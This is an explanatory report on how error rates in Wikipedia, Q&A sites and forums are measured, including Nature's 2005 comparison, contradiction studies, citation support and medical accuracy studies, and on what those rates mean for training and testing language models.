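# The reliability of community-written web text as training data and evidence for AI

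## Community-written text and how its accuracy is measured

Community-written text is web text written and corrected mostly by volunteers. It includes wikis such as Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, and discussion forums. Contributors rarely have to show qualifications, and most of these sites publish their text before anyone checks it. Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are trained on this text and also cite it when they answer questions. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have tried to measure how often it is wrong. Their results range from a fraction of one per cent to several errors per page, and much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted.

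### Three ways to correct a mistake

When someone corrects a wrong date on a wiki page, the next reader sees only the corrected version. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, describe the tools that let editors make such corrections with no review before publication: a feed of every recent change, watch lists for the pages an editor cares about, and an edit history that stores every version of a page with its author and time. Editors can also use the history to revert a page, which restores the whole page to an earlier version. Either way, the wrong text remains only in the history, where few readers look.

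An answer on a question-and-answer site appears alongside other answers to the same question. If it contains a mistake, its author or another user may edit it. Readers may instead vote it down, so that it ranks below better answers, or comment that the method fails. Only an edit removes the mistake, since a downvote or comment leaves it in place with a warning that readers may miss.

Forum posts mostly stay as their authors wrote them. Anyone who disagrees writes a reply, so the thread contains both the false statement and its contradiction, perhaps a few messages apart. Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (2006), in *Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list*, studied an unmoderated email list whose public archive held all of the roughly 248,000 messages sent since 1994. They counted a false statement as corrected when a later message identified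 it and gave the right facts. The original message stayed in the archive, so someone who found it through a search and read nothing else would see no sign that it was wrong.

Correction signals are anything on a site that shows how others judged or changed a text, such as edits, reverts, warning tags, replies and votes. A program that copies only the words loses more from a forum post than from a wiki page, because the wiki page's wording already includes its corrections.

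Language models use community-written text in two ways. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a large collection, including its errors. In grounding, software retrieves documents when somebody asks the finished model a question, and the model bases its answer on them. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that Wikipedia is used in both ways, and also as the source of the correct answers in tests of AI systems. An error in Wikipedia can therefore be marked as the correct answer in a test.

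### Accuracy, completeness and currency

People who ask whether Wikipedia is good may mean different things. Mesgari, Okoli and colleagues (2015) reviewed 110 publications on its content in *The Sum of All Human Knowledge* and separated qualities that earlier reviews had conflated. Accuracy, which they call reliability, is the absence of factual errors. Completeness is how much of a subject the text covers, and currency is how up to date it is.

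A source can be accurate but incomplete. Mesgari and colleagues describe a 2008 study of drug information that found no factual errors in Wikipedia but more omissions than in Medscape Drug Reference, a professionally edited database. Medscape had four factual errors, two of them because nobody had updated the entries in time. Programmers face the same problem with obsolete answers, meaning answers that no longer work or that experts no longer recommend, whether or not they were once right.

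It is hard to measure how up to date an article is. One study in the same review used the number of days since the last edit, and the median was 3 days for higher-quality Wikipedia articles and 46 for lower-quality ones. But a recent edit doesn't mean the whole article is current, because an editor may fix a comma and leave ten-year-old figures in the next sentence.

"Quality" is an even looser term. *Quality and accuracy of online nutrition-related information* (Denniss, Lindberg and McNaughton, 2023) reviewed 64 studies, mostly of ordinary websites rather than community-written ones. Quality scores in that field are usually based on cited sources, financial disclosure and balance, while accuracy means agreement with the scientific literature or official guidelines. Two of the studies tested whether quality and accuracy were correlated. One found a weak correlation of 0.25, and the other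 found a correlation of 0.18 that could have been due to chance. A page can therefore score well on quality and still be inaccurate. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a 2026 review of AI tools, found that studies still define "accuracy" and "completeness" inconsistently.

### Four measures of error

The oldest approach is to count errors per article. An expert reads a whole article and lists its errors, and the researchers divide the total by the number of articles. The journal Nature used this method in 2005 and found about four inaccuracies per science article in Wikipedia and three in Encyclopædia Britannica. The figure depends heavily on length, since a long article has more room for mistakes.

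Counting the share of atomic facts that are wrong avoids the problem of length. An atomic fact is a short statement that carries one piece of information and that a reader can check on its own. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" contains two, a place and a year. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 atomic facts at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia and had an AI system search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample. This figure measures how often other pages contradict a fact, not how often the fact is wrong. The true share of wrong facts could be lower, because the sampled page may be right when two pages disagree, or higher, because the method misses mistakes that no other page contradicts.

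For forums, researchers usually report the share of posts with a false statement. Esquivel and colleagues found 10 false or misleading posts among 4,600, or 0.22%. This measure counts a post with five false sentences the same as a post with one. The total also includes posts that only ask a question or share an experience, which can hardly be false.

The share of page views that show damaged text measures how often readers encounter it. Priedhorsky and colleagues looked for versions of Wikipedia pages that an editor later reverted, where the editor's comment or software suggested a repair of damage. They then estimated how often people had opened each page while it was in that state. Between September 2002 and October 2006, 188 million of 51 billion views, or 0.37%, showed damaged text. The share of saved versions that were damaged was roughly fourteen times as high, at about 5%, because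 editors repaired much of the damage before anyone saw it.

"Damage" in that study covers nonsense, obscenity, spam and deleted text as well as false information, but not honest mistakes that nobody reverted. The detection rule was also rough. Three human judges reviewed a sample of reverted versions and found that the rule had caught 62% of the damaged ones, and that 77% of the versions it caught were damaged.

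The four measures can give very different results for the same site. Suppose a beekeeping wiki has 100 articles, each containing 50 atomic facts. Of these 5,000 facts, 200 are wrong, all in the same 25 articles. Readers open pages 100,000 times in a month. A vandal blanks one page that month, and 300 readers see it blank before an editor reverts the change.

| Measure | Calculation (all numbers invented) | Result |
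|---|---|---|
| Errors per article | 200 ÷ 100 | 2 |
| Share of atomic facts that are wrong | 200 ÷ 5,000 | 4% |
| Share of posts with a false statement, taking each article as one post | 25 ÷ 100 | 25% |
| Share of page views that meet damaged text | 300 ÷ 100,000 | 0.3% |

From the same data, a critic could correctly report that one article in four contains a falsehood, and an admirer that 99.7% of visits are to undamaged text. The other 0.3% doesn't count views of the 200 wrong facts, because nobody has reverted them. If the 25 faulty articles drew 60% of the visits, 60,000 views in the month would be of pages with mistakes, but the last row of the table would not change. Splitting every article into two would lower the errors per article from 2 to 1 without correcting any of them.

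None of these numbers applies directly to a language model. Developers often train on a snapshot, a copy of a site at one moment. A snapshot contains each page once, so the amount of vandalism in it depends on how long vandalism stays up, not on how many people see it. For ordinary mistakes, the share of atomic facts is probably the closest guide, although a model that answers from one retrieved page is exposed to that page's errors, not the average error rate.

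### Where accuracy studies mislead

Checking facts is slow, so samples tend to be small. Mesgari and colleagues list fifteen assessments of Wikipedia's reliability. Ten covered fewer than 50 articles, and one of those covered only three. Some researchers also narrowed the pool of articles by hand before sampling at random. One comparison, for example, used nine history articles from groups its author had chosen deliberately. In nutrition research, Denniss and colleagues rated only 13 of the 64 studies they reviewed at low risk of bias, and sample selection was a typical weakness.

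Even a properly random sample leaves a wide margin of error. The 700 facts that Semnani and colleagues drew give a 99% interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The forum figure of 0.22% is based on only ten false posts, so it is proportionally about as imprecise (a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 0.1% to 0.4%), and it describes a single mailing list. Dhatariya (2006), in *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, objected that breast cancer is common and gets plenty of media attention, and that in his experience people know much less about rarer diseases. He offered anecdote rather than data, but a random sample from one list cannot show whether lists about rarer diseases contain more errors.

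Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error. In the breast cancer study, a general practitioner reviewed the posts and marked 32 statements as possibly false or misleading. His two colleagues upheld 10 of them. If all 32 had counted, the error rate would have been 0.70%, about three times the published figure. The colleagues judged only the statements he had marked, so any errors he missed were not counted.

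Priedhorsky and colleagues had the same trouble when three judges sorted damaged Wikipedia text by type. At least one judge saw misinformation in 126 cases, but all three saw it in only 28 of them. The judges were unanimous in 23 of 31 cases where someone had deleted almost the entire page. Recognising a false claim may take some knowledge of the subject, which noticing a blank page does not.

Expert reviewers can be wrong too. *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica's rebuttal of the 2005 comparison in which it was one of the two encyclopedias reviewed, complained that Nature had never checked its reviewers' assertions. One reviewer had marked the Italian town of Crotone as a misspelling of "Crotona". Nature (2006) conceded the point but replied that its reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so any mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias equally. This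 is a good defence of the comparison but a weaker one of the totals, since false alarms would inflate both counts.

The same dispute was about omissions. Britannica's article on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, described the reaction in words, and the lack of a chemical equation was counted as an inaccuracy. Accuracy studies commonly consider omissions, and 14 of the 47 that Denniss and colleagues reviewed assessed comprehensiveness. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Wikipedia has guidelines against including drug dosages in medical entries, according to *Wikipedia as a gateway to biomedical research*, but dosage was one of the topics on which Wikipedia lost marks in the 2008 drug study.

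Such verdicts reflect a disagreement about what an encyclopedia article is for. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?* notes that medical researchers criticize articles both for leaving out what a professional textbook would contain and for being too dense for the average reader. It also compares two studies, each of 100 randomly chosen drugs. The first found excellent accuracy, while the second, nine years later, rated nearly two-thirds of the articles poor. McGill attributes the difference to sampling. Sampling can't be the full explanation, because the later study covered only chemotherapy drugs and marked articles down largely for missing information.

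Omissions should still be counted separately. Mesgari and colleagues cite a study of 35 Wikipedia articles on surgical procedures. The doctors who read the articles found no overt errors, but 13 of the articles left out the risks of the operation, so a patient could be badly misinformed without reading a false sentence.

Finally, accuracy measurements go out of date. Wikipedia had about 3.7 million articles in all languages when the 2005 comparison appeared, and McGill's more recent count is 63 million. Wikipedia can also change much faster. The 2008 drug study found that its entries improved markedly within 90 days. In the data of Priedhorsky and colleagues, the chance of encountering damage in the final month was 0.67%, nearly twice the average for the whole period. Accuracy does not always improve with time. *The Past and Present of Breast Cancer Resources*, which concerns ordinary websites,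 rated 63% of sites completely accurate in 2011 and 28% in 2019.

Even so, old findings remain in use. Smith (2020), in *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts*, found that the studies of whether Wikipedia suits patients dated from 2008 to 2013, and doubted that they were still relevant. Sixteen of the nutrition studies that Denniss and colleagues reviewed did not report when the researchers had collected their pages, so readers cannot tell what period the findings describe.

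## Error rates in Wikipedia articles

The best-known measurement of Wikipedia's accuracy dates from December 2005, when the journal Nature compared Wikipedia's entries on 42 scientific topics, including some biographies of scientists, with those in Encyclopædia Britannica. Most later studies counted something different, so their figures rarely show whether Wikipedia has improved since.

### The Nature comparison of 2005

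Nature sent each entry to a specialist without revealing where it came from. According to Mesgari and colleagues, the reviewers had published in Nature. They listed every factual error, omission and misleading statement they found, and picked out serious errors, such as the misinterpretation of an important concept.

| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, omissions or misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
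| Per article (divided by 42) | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors | 4 | 4 |
| Serious errors per article | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Wikipedia had about a third more faults than Britannica, but the counts are small, so this estimate is imprecise. If errors occurred independently, a 95% interval for Wikipedia's excess would run from 4% to 67%. Errors probably cluster in weak articles, which would widen the interval. The tie on serious errors is even less informative, because a count of four is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about one to ten.

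Britannica complained that Nature never checked its reviewers' assertions. It also objected that reviewers had seen only excerpts of some of its articles, and that Nature had assembled some texts from several entries, including entries from Britannica's edition for young readers. Britannica said many of the supposed errors were differences of editorial opinion. It also criticized Nature for announcing that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica after counting a third more errors in Wikipedia.

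Nature admitted that it had compiled some of the Britannica texts but denied that this invalidated the result. It said it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias in some cases. It also complained that Britannica hadn't raised its concerns privately before publishing them, but this doesn't affect the numbers.

The objection about excerpts is partly valid. A reviewer who sees only part of an article may mark something as missing when it appears in another part. But that mistake would inflate Britannica's count, so correcting it would leave Wikipedia further behind. Correcting for differences of opinion would have the same effect if they affected Britannica more. The complaint about the headline is a fair criticism of presentation, although whether a third more faults counts as "close" is a matter of judgment.

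Britannica also argued that its own faults were more often omissions, while Wikipedia's were more often false statements. This is potentially the most important objection, because a reader or a language model can learn a falsehood from a false statement but not from an omission. If Britannica was right, the gap in outright errors was larger than 162 to 123. However, Britannica sorted the faults itself, knowing which were its own. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that Wikipedia's science entries in 2005 had more faults than Britannica's, but not many times more. The figure of four per article depends too much on unchecked judgements to serve as an absolute error rate.

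### Other expert comparisons

In October 2004, a year before Nature's test, experts for the German computing magazine c't evaluated 66 articles from various fields in the German Wikipedia and two commercial rivals, Brockhaus Multimedial and Microsoft Encarta. Wikipedia scored 3.6 out of 5, an overall mark that can't be converted into an error rate. In February 2007 c't tried 150 search terms in four digital encyclopedias and examined 56 of the terms closely. This time it reported specifically on errors, and found no more in Wikipedia than in the commercial products. The two tests are useful mainly because they covered another language and subjects outside science.

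Mesgari and colleagues list fifteen reliability assessments. Nine were favourable to Wikipedia or found it equal to its competitors, and six were unfavourable. Four of the six concerned health. The reviewers warn against simply counting verdicts, and an unfavourable verdict did not always mean that a study had found false statements. One of the six examined thousands of articles on American elections, candidates and office holders. Its author judged them "almost always" accurate but found omissions "extremely frequent".

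Other studies in the review had similar results. A 2009 test of articles on seven major Western philosophers found no outright errors, but the articles covered only 51% of what experts agreed was important. In another study, 106 randomly chosen articles averaged 5.1 out of 7 for accuracy and 4.2 for completeness.

Estimates of errors per article vary widely with the definition of an error, even for the same encyclopedia at about the same time. In 2006, the historian Roy Rosenzweig compared 25 Wikipedia biographies of Americans with other reference works and found four clear-cut factual errors, or 0.16 per article. Nature's figure of 3.9 is 24 times as high. Most of the gap seems likely to come from Rosenzweig counting only plain mistakes of fact, while Nature's reviewers also counted omissions and anything they found misleading. History may also have been easier to get right than science.

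### Errors in featured articles

All of those assessments appeared by 2011. A more recent count of errors per article used an AI model as the reviewer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had written that the company's GPT-5 model found at least one error in almost every Wikipedia page he read. Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, tested this on featured articles, the hardest material he could think of. These are the 0.1% of English Wikipedia articles that have passed a community review for accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style, and one appears on the main page each day. For 31 days, Bayer asked GPT-5 to find at least one error in that day's article, then checked its replies against the sources himself (Bayer, 2025, *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*).

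Bayer accepted at least one error in 28 of the 31 articles. The article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave 70 floors in its summary box and 67 in its opening text, apparently because a vandal had changed the box in 2020. An article on a snooker tournament said that a player had "required four snookers" in the final, apparently because an editor tidying the prose had misread "foul shots" as "four". Bayer called a few of the corrections nitpicky but considered the large majority serious enough to matter.

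GPT-5 also flagged errors that did not exist. It marked plainly visible text as missing, probably because OpenAI's software had failed to read some of Wikipedia's formatting. It flagged the source for a video game's sales figure as being about a different game, but the source gave the right figure further down. Without a human check, the error count would have been too high.

The 90% figure does not imply more errors per article than the four that Nature found. If errors were scattered at random among articles, an average of about 2.3 per article would be enough for 90% of articles to contain at least one. If a featured article contained 500 atomic facts (an invented number), 2.3 errors would mean that fewer than one fact in 200 was wrong. This estimate is a minimum, since GPT-5 surely missed some errors, and it depends on one editor's judgement of what counts as an error.

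### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Experts cannot check billions of facts, so Semnani and colleagues looked for contradictions, which a reader can confirm using Wikipedia alone.

The researchers set the sample size in advance. Estimating a percentage to within 5 points with 99% confidence requires a sample of at least z² × p(1 − p) ÷ E², where z is 2.576 (the standard value for 99% confidence), E is the margin of error, 0.05, and p is the unknown share, set at 0.5 because that value requires the largest sample. The result is 664 facts, so their sample of 700 was enough.

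The AI system CLAIRE searches Wikipedia for passages related to a fact, reads them and uses what it finds to plan the next search. It can also look up an unfamiliar term or work out which of several similarly named people a passage describes. Finally, it scores from 0 to 1 how likely it is that another passage contradicts the fact.

CLAIRE flagged 44 items, or 6.3% of the sample, as possible contradictions, but almost half were false alarms. Shared names often cause such mistakes. For example, one Wikipedia article gives 1859 as the birth year of Jonathan Browning, a half-brother of the gunmaker John Browning, while another gives 1805 for their father, a gunmaker also named Jonathan Browning. A rounded population figure can also be mistaken for a contradiction.

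The 99% interval follows from the 23 confirmed cases:

- The share is 23 ÷ 700 = 0.0329, or 3.3%.
- The standard error, which measures how much the share would vary from sample to sample, is √(0.0329 × 0.9671 ÷ 700) = 0.00674.
- The margin is 2.576 × 0.00674 = 0.0174, or 1.7 percentage points.
- The interval is therefore 1.6% to 5.0%.

This formula is somewhat rough for a count as low as 23, but the Wilson interval, a common alternative for small shares, gives a similar range of 1.9% to 5.5%.

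The 3.3% is a lower bound because people checked only the flagged facts. If CLAIRE missed a contradiction for one of the other 656, the study counted that fact as consistent. Such misses are likely, since CLAIRE classified only 69% of facts correctly on a separate set that people had already labelled. If it found 60% of contradictions, a rate chosen only for illustration, the true share would be 5.5%. The interval doesn't account for missed contradictions because it covers only the sampling error from choosing 700 facts.

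The review by Bayer (2025), *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, gets the number in its title by applying 3.3% to the whole encyclopedia. "At least" is correct in that missed contradictions would raise the total, but it ignores sampling error. Semnani and colleagues give a range of 37.6 million to 121.9 million, so the sample is also compatible with a figure less than half as large.

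### Why a contradiction rate is not an error rate

A contradicted fact can still be true. Wikipedia's article on the Brazilian architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. Either fact would count as contradicted if sampled, although only one of them can be right. If an error on one page contradicts correct facts on five others, all six facts count as contradicted even though five are true.

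Some disagreements between articles don't involve a clear mistake. Two articles may date an event differently because historians do, and each may follow a respectable source. Conversely, an error that editors have copied onto several pages produces no contradiction between them.

The share of facts that are wrong equals the contradicted share times its error rate, plus the uncontradicted share times its error rate. If 3.3% of facts are contradicted and half of those are wrong, they contribute 1.65 percentage points. If 1% of the uncontradicted facts are also wrong, the total error rate is 2.6%, and if 4% are wrong, it is 5.5%. The 50%, 1% and 4% error rates are invented for illustration. Semnani and colleagues did not measure errors among uncontradicted facts, and the total depends far more on that error rate than on the contradicted share, which they did measure.

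### Contradictions by subject and type

Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject. History has the highest, at 17.7%, followed by everyday life at 16.9% and society and social sciences at 14.3%. Mathematics has the lowest, at 5.6%, and the other six subjects fall between 9.4% and 11.3%. All of these rates are higher than the overall rate of 3.3%, so the subject rates and the overall rate can't be shares of the same thing.

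The appendix describes these figures as percentages of "potentially inconsistent" claims, the term the researchers also use for the 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged before anyone checked them. The figures should therefore be compared with 6.3% rather than 3.3%.

The subject rates still don't fully fit the overall rate of 6.3%. If each of the 700 facts belonged to exactly one subject, the average of the subject rates, weighted by the number of facts in each, would have to equal the overall rate. Only mathematics is below 6.3%, and every other subject is at 9.4% or above, so more than four-fifths of the sample would have to be about mathematics, which can't be right for a random sample of Wikipedia. Perhaps many of the facts fitted no subject, or the breakdown used a different set of facts. Semnani and colleagues don't say how many facts each subject contained.

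The 17.7% is therefore not the share of history facts that are wrong, or even the share that people confirmed as contradicted. The order of the subjects may still reflect a real difference, since numbers and dates in history articles plausibly clash more often than formulas do. But if the rates come from the 700 facts, each subject had only about four flags on average, so a few different flags could change the order.

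The types of contradiction come from a larger collection called WikiCollide. To build it, the researchers took passages from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors regard as especially important and split them into 89,300 atomic facts. An AI filter kept the 1,880 that looked most likely to be contradicted. After discarding facts that didn't faithfully reflect their source passages, people labelled the remaining 955 and found 331 contradictions.

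| Type of contradiction | Share of the 331 |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Numbers that differ by more | 31.7% |
| Logical conflict, such as a direct denial | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Identity of a person or organisation | 6.0% |
| Classification | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

More than half of the contradictions involve numbers. Many of the one-unit differences are between years, so dates account for more contradictions than their own row shows. Because the filter selected facts that looked contradictory, 331 out of 955 is not an estimate of how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. The filter may also have been better at detecting conflicting numbers than subtler disagreements, which would inflate the share of numerical contradictions.

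### Contradictions in AI test sets

AmbigQA is an AI test that takes its answers from Wikipedia, and each of its questions is supposed to have only one answer. Semnani and colleagues turned the questions and answers into statements and searched the matching snapshot of Wikipedia for contradictions. They found a different answer elsewhere in Wikipedia for 4.0% (±1.1 percentage points) of the examples.

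FEVEROUS tests whether a system can tell if Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. Among the claims labelled as supported, 7.3% (± 0.5 points) conflicted with another passage in Wikipedia. For example, according to one article, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a French title in 1515, but another article dates the title's creation to 23 years earlier. A system that found the second article could reasonably answer "refuted" and be marked wrong.

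These percentages make small differences between high-scoring systems hard to interpret, because some lost points may reflect which Wikipedia page a system relied on. They don't mean that 4.0% or 7.3% of the official answers are false, since in many cases the official answer may be correct.

### Whether cited sources support the text

Wikipedia's editors are supposed to cite published sources so that readers can check the articles. A citation makes a sentence look checked, but the source doesn't always contain the claim. In an early comparison that Mesgari and colleagues describe, verifiable sources supported 90% of the facts in nine Wikipedia history articles, compared with 98% for Britannica and the Dictionary of American History. The author treated this as evidence that Wikipedia was less accurate, but it shows only that fewer of Wikipedia's facts could be verified.

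More recent research found considerably higher failure rates. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) compared claims in articles about notable people with the sources the articles cite. About 27% of the claims they examined in the main text had no support in the publicly accessible cited sources. The opening section of an article usually has few citations because it is meant to summarise the text below it, so they compared its claims with the rest of the article. About 20% had no support there.

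They also tried to trace claims from the opening section through the main text to an outside source, and failed for more than 80% of them. If the two steps failed independently at the rates above, 58% of the claims would still reach a source (0.80 × 0.73). Many of the failures must therefore have another cause, which could include books and paywalled articles that the researchers couldn't read, so the share of claims that are unsupported may be lower than 80%.

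The 27% is not an error rate either, because a fact can be true even if its citation does not support it. An editor may end a paragraph with a citation that supports only some of its sentences, or cite the wrong one of two books. The study also covers only biographies, so the rate could be quite different for chemistry or geography.

The featured articles that Bayer checked show how an article's text can come to differ from its sources. One article said that the Pelješac peninsula in Croatia had no roads until 1946. Its source said there were no roads for vehicles but mentioned older ones for pack animals. The article on the red-billed quelea, an African bird, once said without a source that the species reached Réunion "in 2000-s". Another editor took this for a typo and changed it to "in 2000". Much later, somebody added a citation for the whole section, possibly without checking that date,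 and this made the date look as well supported as the rest of the section.

A claim can match its cited source and still be false. Another featured article said that People magazine had ranked the actor Chris Pratt second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. The cited news report says the same, but Bayer concluded that the magazine probably never gave him an official ranking. A source can also be retracted after an editor cites it. In a 2025 study that Bayer summarises, Shi, Yu and colleagues found 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers on Wikipedia. They classed 71.6% of the citations as problematic, either because an editor had added them before the retraction or because the text didn't mention it.

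AI chatbots have made unsupported citations easier to produce. Wiki Education, which trains students and other newcomers to edit, brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English Wikipedia, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Its staff ran participants' work through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and checked the flagged articles against their sources. Wiki Education found that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed this check. The staff cut some articles down to short outlines and proposed others for deletion.

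This figure can't be compared directly with the 27% for biographies, because one counts articles and the other counts claims, and an article with many claims has many chances to fail. The figure also comes from text that a detector had already flagged, so it applies to suspected chatbot writing, not to new articles in general.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline against adding text from chatbots. In Wiki Education's student programme, the share of added text that the AI detector Pangram flags peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. When Pangram flags a passage, staff remove it from any live article and ask the participant to quote the part of the source that supports each claim. Staff can't tell how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

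## How accuracy varies by topic and language

Four of the six unfavourable assessments that Mesgari and colleagues listed concerned health, which might suggest that Wikipedia is weaker on medicine than on other subjects. Later studies of its medical articles disagree so widely that they can't all have measured the same thing. In 2014 alone, one study led newspapers to report that 90% of Wikipedia's medical entries were inaccurate, and another put the accuracy of its drug articles at 99.7%.

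### The "90% inaccurate" study

Robert Hasty of Campbell University in North Carolina and his colleagues chose one Wikipedia article for each of the ten medical conditions on which the United States spends most. They printed all ten on 25 April 2012 because the live pages kept changing, according to eWeek's *Wikipedia Articles on Medical Conditions Riddled With Errors*. Two junior doctors then read each article to find every statement of fact and check it against a peer-reviewed source published or updated in the previous five years (Byrne, 2014, *Wikipedia – is it fit for patient consumption?*).

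The researchers reported a statistically significant difference between Wikipedia and the medical literature for nine of the ten conditions. The 90% figure in newspapers comes from these test results. The reviewers found mismatches in all ten articles, including the one without a significant difference.

The tests were also the wrong ones, as several critics pointed out in letters to the journal, all headed with the study's own title, which begins *Wikipedia vs Peer-Reviewed Medical Literature*. Hasty's team used McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results, such as whether Wikipedia and a textbook are each right about the same 100 facts. But the reviewers had recorded only one result per fact: whether Wikipedia matched the literature. Gurzell (2014) reproduced 29 of the study's 30 P values by entering the two reviewers' totals as if they were pairs. (A P value is the probability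 of a difference at least this large arising by chance.)

Chen (2014) showed that the test result for one group of Wikipedia statements about osteoarthritis depends on which reviewer is listed first. The first reviewer matched 9 statements and failed to match 4, while the second matched 19 and failed to match 13. The test compares the first reviewer's 4 failures with the second reviewer's 19 successes and gives a P value of 0.003, which looks like strong evidence. If the second reviewer is listed first, the test compares 13 failures with 9 successes and the P value becomes 0.522, even though the statements and the reviewers' judgments are the same.

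Hasty, in *Response*, said that the table's row labels were wrong and that the rows should have stood for the peer-reviewed literature. For lung cancer, he gave proportions of 0.49 for the literature and 0.77 for Wikipedia. That would mean Wikipedia did better than the literature, which can hardly be the intended result. Under the original labels, 0.49 is the first reviewer's share of the 201 statements. Hasty also wrote that his team "did not measure the accuracy" but estimated whether the difference was significant.

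The raw counts are more useful than the tests. Chen averaged them and found that 78% of Wikipedia's statements matched the literature, with a 95% interval of 72% to 85%. Fitterling had written in the journal's editorial, *Wikipedia: Proceed With Caution*, that the statements mostly disagreed with the literature.

The remaining 22% is a poor estimate of how many statements were false, because the reviewers often disagreed. Heilman and Furst, in *Is Wikipedia's Medical Content Really 90% Wrong?*, report that the two reviewers of an article disagreed in 37% of cases. If each had marked a random 22% of statements, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.22 × 0.78, or 34%. Unless the statements that both reviewers checked were unusual, their agreement was no better than chance. Heilman and Furst edit Wikipedia's medical articles, so they have an interest in the outcome, but independent critics found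 similar problems.

Leo and Lacasse (2014) obtained a small part of the data, covering depression, and examined two of the supposed errors. One was Wikipedia's statement that antidepressants had not been found to benefit children. A reviewer had rejected it because US regulators had approved fluoxetine (Prozac) for children aged eight and over. Leo and Lacasse replied that in one of the two trials behind that approval, 65% of children improved on the drug and 53% on a placebo, which was not a statistically significant difference. Hasty countered that the reviewer had also cited a meta-analysis of 19 studies showing an overall benefit, and that the article should have mentioned the controversy. Wikipedia did present one side of an unresolved dispute as settled, but that is a lack of balance, and counting it as a factual error makes the error rate hard to interpret.

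Fraser (2014) also objected to the choice of articles. For example, lung cancer represented all cancers, and depression represented all mental disorders. Byrne noted that the study didn't include the locations of the errors, so Wikipedia's editors could not correct them.

### Drug articles: false or incomplete?

In *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014), Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues looked for textbook facts in the German Wikipedia, whereas Hasty's reviewers had started with Wikipedia's sentences and looked for support elsewhere. Kräenbring's team picked 100 drugs at random from 300 taught to medical students in Munich. They collected facts from two German textbooks about each drug's uses, mechanism, side effects and contraindications (reasons not to take it), and about how the body processes it, and kept only the facts that appeared in both books.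 They reported that Wikipedia's drug information was 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete.

Their paper defines accuracy as the number of correct statements in Wikipedia divided by the number of textbook statements. That formula can't give the reported 99.7%, because Wikipedia lacked 16.2% of the textbook statements. Presumably they divided by the number of textbook statements that Wikipedia contained. The missing 16.2% came to 224 statements, so the textbooks had about 1,380 in all. Wikipedia would have had about 1,160 of them, with three or four wrong.

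This impressive result applies only to the best-established facts about commonly taught drugs. The two German textbooks shared only 55% of their content, and the researchers left out the rest. They also didn't check Wikipedia claims that were not in both textbooks, so an article could have got every fact they checked right and still been wrong about a recent trial.

The completeness figure depends on what a reader needs. Six pharmacology lecturers reviewed the 224 missing statements and judged 140 of them irrelevant to a basic course. Excluding those raises completeness to 93.9%.

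The 2023 study of chemotherapy drugs rated most of the articles poor, but the faults that the McGill Office for Science and Society mentions are omissions of routes of administration and contraindications, so the ratings don't necessarily contradict the findings above. Omissions alone also led to low scores in a similar study of the Spanish Wikipedia. *Population interest in and adequacy of the information on the safety of antineoplastic agents* (Climent-Ballester, García-Salom and Sanz-Valero, 2025) checked the articles on nine widely used cancer drugs for 25 kinds of information. All nine articles gave the drug's use and eight gave side effects, but only one gave contraindications and none mentioned interactions with other drugs. The articles met 29 of 225 criteria, or 13%. Some of the criteria, such as what to do after a spillage, belong in a safety data sheet more than in an encyclopedia.

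*Scope, completeness, and accuracy of drug information in Wikipedia* (Clauson, Polen and colleagues, 2008) reports the same pattern, with 48 omissions in Wikipedia and 14 in Medscape.

| Study and edition | False statements | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Clauson and colleagues, English | None found | Answers 76% complete |
| Kräenbring and colleagues, German | About 0.3% | 16.2% of textbook facts |
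| Kräenbring and colleagues, English | Similar to German | 6.9% of textbook facts |
| Climent-Ballester and colleagues, Spanish | Not measured | 87% of criteria unmet |

The 2014 and 2023 drug studies therefore seem to differ mostly over completeness. Omissions may do less harm to a language model than to a patient who reads only one article, because the model may get the missing fact from another source.

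### Settled and disputed medicine

Textbook facts are an easy test of Wikipedia's accuracy. In a study at Thomas Jefferson University, about 98% of its information on cancer matched textbooks, according to HealthDay's *Wikipedia Accurate on Cancer Facts, But Hard to Read* (2011). But the researchers also found Wikipedia "poor at discussing controversial issues", as eCampus News reported in *Study suggests Wikipedia is accurate … and a little dull* (2010). The study examined only ten cancer entries, and Lawrence, one of the researchers, warned that it would probably have missed the problem if 1% of articles were severely flawed. At that rate, a random sample of ten articles would include at least one severely flawed article only about 10% of the time.

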